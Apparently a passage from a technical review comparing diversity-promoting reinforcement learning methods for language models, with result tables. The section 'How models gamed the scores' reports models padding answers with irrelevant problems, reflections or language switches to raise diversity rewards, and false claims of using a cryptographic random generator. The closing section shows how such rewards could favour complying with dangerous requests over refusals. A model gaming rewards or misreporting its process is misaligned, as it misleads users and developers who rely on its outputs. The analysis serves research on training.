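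In broader tests, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on GSM8K. Both used an α of 1 and four answers per prompt. The table compares DQO with training on reward alone and training with an entropy term. Variety is the share of four-word sequences that are unique among ten answers. Quality is a reward model's score on Dolly and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K.

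| Training | Dolly: variety | First answer | Best of ten | GSM8K: variety | First answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Entropy term | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO improved the best of ten answers on both tasks. The entropy term did slightly better on mathematics but lowered quality on Dolly. DQO's small gain in first-answer quality on Dolly is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues give the same setting a score of 6.56 in another comparison. The difference between the two scores is more than twice DQO's lead over training on reward alone.

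These measures of variety count words, although the method is meant to promote differences in meaning. In a small study, people rated DQO's answers as more varied on 17 of 18 prompts and were neutral on the other.

The balance between variety and quality depends on the number added to the diagonal. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.1 on Dolly, the share of unique four-word runs rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but first-answer quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44. At 0.5, both variety and quality were slightly higher than at 1.

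### DARLING: a classifier that groups equivalent answers

Li and colleagues compared DivPO and GRPO with their own method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). DARLING replaces embedding distance with a classifier that predicts whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. They trained the classifier on human judgements from NoveltyBench, and its predictions matched human judgements on 78% of held-out pairs.

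DARLING multiplies each answer's quality reward by its diversity, which is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. If six of eight answers recommend boxing, one judo and one wrestling, each boxing answer has a diversity of 2/7 and the other two have a diversity of 1. If all eight have a quality of 1, the boxing answers score 0.29 and the others score 1. This doesn't guarantee good answers, since the judo answer would still outscore the boxing answers if its quality were only 0.3.

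Li and colleagues tested DARLING on the 8B Llama model from their DivPO comparison and on Llama 3.3 70B. The EQ-Bench ratings in the table come from a creative writing test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares models, and higher is better.

| Model and training | distinct_k | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
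| with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

DARLING beat GRPO on all three measures at both sizes, and the 70B model became more varied than it was before training. The distinct_k scores favour DARLING somewhat, because NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgements as DARLING's. The win rates and EQ-Bench ratings don't have this problem.

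Part of the improvement came from a change unrelated to diversity. DARLING omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that turns tiny, noisy differences between similar answers into large ones. Omitting this step from GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, closing more than half of the gap to DARLING, but raised distinct_k only to 2.28. When DARLING kept the division, its distinct_k was 3.35. Adding the diversity and quality scores instead of multiplying them worked nearly as well, with a distinct_k of 5.23.

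For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise different solution strategies, using labels from Llama 3.3 70B. With Qwen3 4B, first-attempt accuracy averaged 26.9% over four tests, against 23.4% with GRPO. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, and for the 14B model it rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. The method was meant to increase variety, but here it also improved single answers, perhaps because the model explored more strategies during training.

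### How models gamed the scores

A model can raise its diversity score without giving the user more choice. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the final answer on GSM8K, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one case, it correctly answered that Gretchen has 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated problem about powers of five. The extra text changed the embedding but could not reduce the model's reward for correctness.

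When the diversity term was multiplied by the similarity between prompt and answer, the model added text that looked related to the prompt. For example, after working out how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it invented a new problem about Bobby's dog. The model stopped adding such text when a reward model scored the whole answer, which is why the main GSM8K experiments use a reward model even though a program could check the results.

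Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced their classifier with the share of four-word runs that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model often switched languages or reflected on the problem's difficulty. In one case, it gave its final answer and then wrote about what it had learned and how hard the question was. Its first-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's. On general requests, this version matched DARLING's quality but had a distinct_k of only 3.59.

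The learned classifier avoided the worst of this, but the answers Li and colleagues print show a subtler change. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and said that no reasoning was needed. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ.

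Before training, the model gave 53 four times when asked to pick a number. Afterwards it gave 53 twice, 67 once and 73 once, and three of these four answers included a claim to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. The claim is almost certainly false, since the model was only writing text. Four answers are too few to show how common such claims became, but distinct_k would not penalise them.

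### Even shares among good answers

Some methods start from a target, such as making all correct answers equally likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) does this for problems with checkable answers. A reward for correctness alone doesn't distinguish a model that always uses one correct solution from a model that uses ten equally often. In training, however, the common solution appears in more samples and so receives more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. UCPO maximises

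log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q),

where Z is the total probability of correct answers, q describes how that probability is divided among them, and u is an even division. For any positive τ, the only optimum gives all the probability to correct answers in equal shares.

UCPO gives rarer correct answers a larger share of the reinforcement, which GRPO would divide equally among all correct answers. If τ is 0.5 and the model assigns one of two correct answers nine times the probability of the other, the more probable answer gets 30% of the reinforcement and the rarer one gets 70%.

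The theory treats all solutions that use the same strategy as one answer, but the weights depend on the probability of each text. Two long solutions can easily differ by 5 in log-probability, a factor of 148 in probability, just because one has unusual wording. The less probable text then gets 75% of the reinforcement, even if both use the same strategy.

In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. First-attempt accuracy hardly changed on the two 7B models and fell by 2 points on the smallest model. The largest gain on a single test was 13.3 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5 7B, which amounts to four of the test's 30 problems. UCPO's correct solutions also contained more distinct equations, so the extra successes probably reflect some real variety in method.

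*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets target probabilities for the actions of agents that learn from recorded attempts. The method, DDO, returns to a point in a successful attempt, has a larger model try other actions there, and records which ones also lead to success. If the reference model chooses one successful action 90% of the time and another 10%, DDO by default takes the square root of those 9:1 odds and aims for 3:1, or 75% and 25%.

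DDO doesn't update its scores as the model changes, but it avoids the overshooting of ordinary preference pairs by using a partial label. In this example, with β at 0.1, the loss gives a weight of 53% to the rarer action as the winner and 47% to the common one, so it is lowest at odds of exactly 3 to 1. To move judo and boxing from odds of 8 to 1 to an even split, the label would be 55%, the same share Won and colleagues derived. Pairs of a success and a failure keep the usual DPO label.

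Ko and colleagues tested DDO with Qwen3 1.7B on navigation tasks, rule-changing puzzles and online shopping. DDO succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 68% for DPO and 66% for the reference model. It found 0.40 different successful routes per attempt, compared with 0.31 for DPO, 0.36 for the reference model, and 0.32 and 0.33 for two adaptations of DivPO. On the navigation tasks, targeting fully even shares gave a lower success rate than the default setting (87% against 92%) and fewer different routes.

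### Numbered modes

Even a perfectly balanced model repeats itself, because it generates each answer independently. If it recommends four cities equally often, four answers will name all four cities only 9% of the time. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MODA, a method that trains a single model to behave differently depending on a numbered token in its input. If the model learned to recommend a different city for each of four tokens, four answers, one for each token, could cover all four cities every time.

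The developer doesn't have to describe the modes in advance. MODA rewards an answer for being different only if it exceeds a quality threshold, which depends on the prompt and on a frozen reference model. The threshold is meant to prevent language switching, verbosity and irrelevant answers. Diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, rose by 29.1%, and general capability rose by 22.4% over the base model. The comparison with a base model doesn't separate the effect of the modes from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

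Using modes also means that fixed preferences are part of the design. For example, one mode might always write gloomy stories. This is harmless if users receive answers from every mode, but not if an application always uses the same mode number.

### The cost of fresh groups

The diversity scores take little compute. Chen and colleagues report that a training step on story writing took 22.5 seconds with DQO and 21.0 without it, and the times for their other tasks hardly differed. UCPO reuses the answers that GRPO has already sampled and needs about the same amount of compute. DARLING's classifier compares up to 28 pairs in each group of eight answers.

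The main computational burden is generating new answers throughout training, which offline DPO avoids. Li and colleagues list settings of ten passes through 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, which require 800,000 answers. ReDiPO generated its initial set of about 177,000 answers only once, before rewriting. DDO also collects its data in advance, but it needs a capable model to explore the alternatives and an environment that can return to an earlier state. Ko and colleagues used a 122B model for the exploration. When they replaced it with a 35B model, success on the navigation tasks fell from 92% to 87%.

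### Which preferences a group score can correct

Group scoring does remove the standing preference for judo over boxing. Suppose these are the only two answers and judo's share is p. On average, a judo answer differs from a fraction 1 − p of the others in its group, and a boxing answer from a fraction p. Under DARLING, and ignoring the KL penalty, their expected scores are equal when

p = quality of judo / ( quality of judo + quality of boxing ).

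Judo's advantage disappears at 50% if both are equally good, and at one third if judo is half as good. The pressure would continue past either point with preference pairs that always favour judo.

The correction works for features that become less distinctive as they spread, such as a choice of sport or an unhappy ending. It fails for features that make answers easier to tell apart even when every answer has them, such as unrelated problems, reflections and long justifications. For example, eight different digressions can make eight answers look distinct, so a model that dropped its digression would lose reward no matter how common digressions had become.

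A group score also can't correct anything its classifier or embedding doesn't detect. If the classifier distinguishes stories only by plot, the model can end every story unhappily without losing any diversity reward. The risk of a fixed content preference therefore comes partly from how the score defines difference. Chen and colleagues found that several embedding networks gave similar results, but they compared quality and variety of wording, which would not reveal a shift in mood or politics.

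Refusals are a particular concern because they resemble one another. If seven of eight answers to a dangerous request are equivalent refusals and the eighth complies, DARLING gives each refusal a diversity of 1/7 and the compliant answer a diversity of 1. The compliant answer gets the higher score unless the reward model rates its quality below one seventh of a refusal's. A quality threshold like MODA's would help only if the reward model reliably scored harmful answers below it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing harmful requests.
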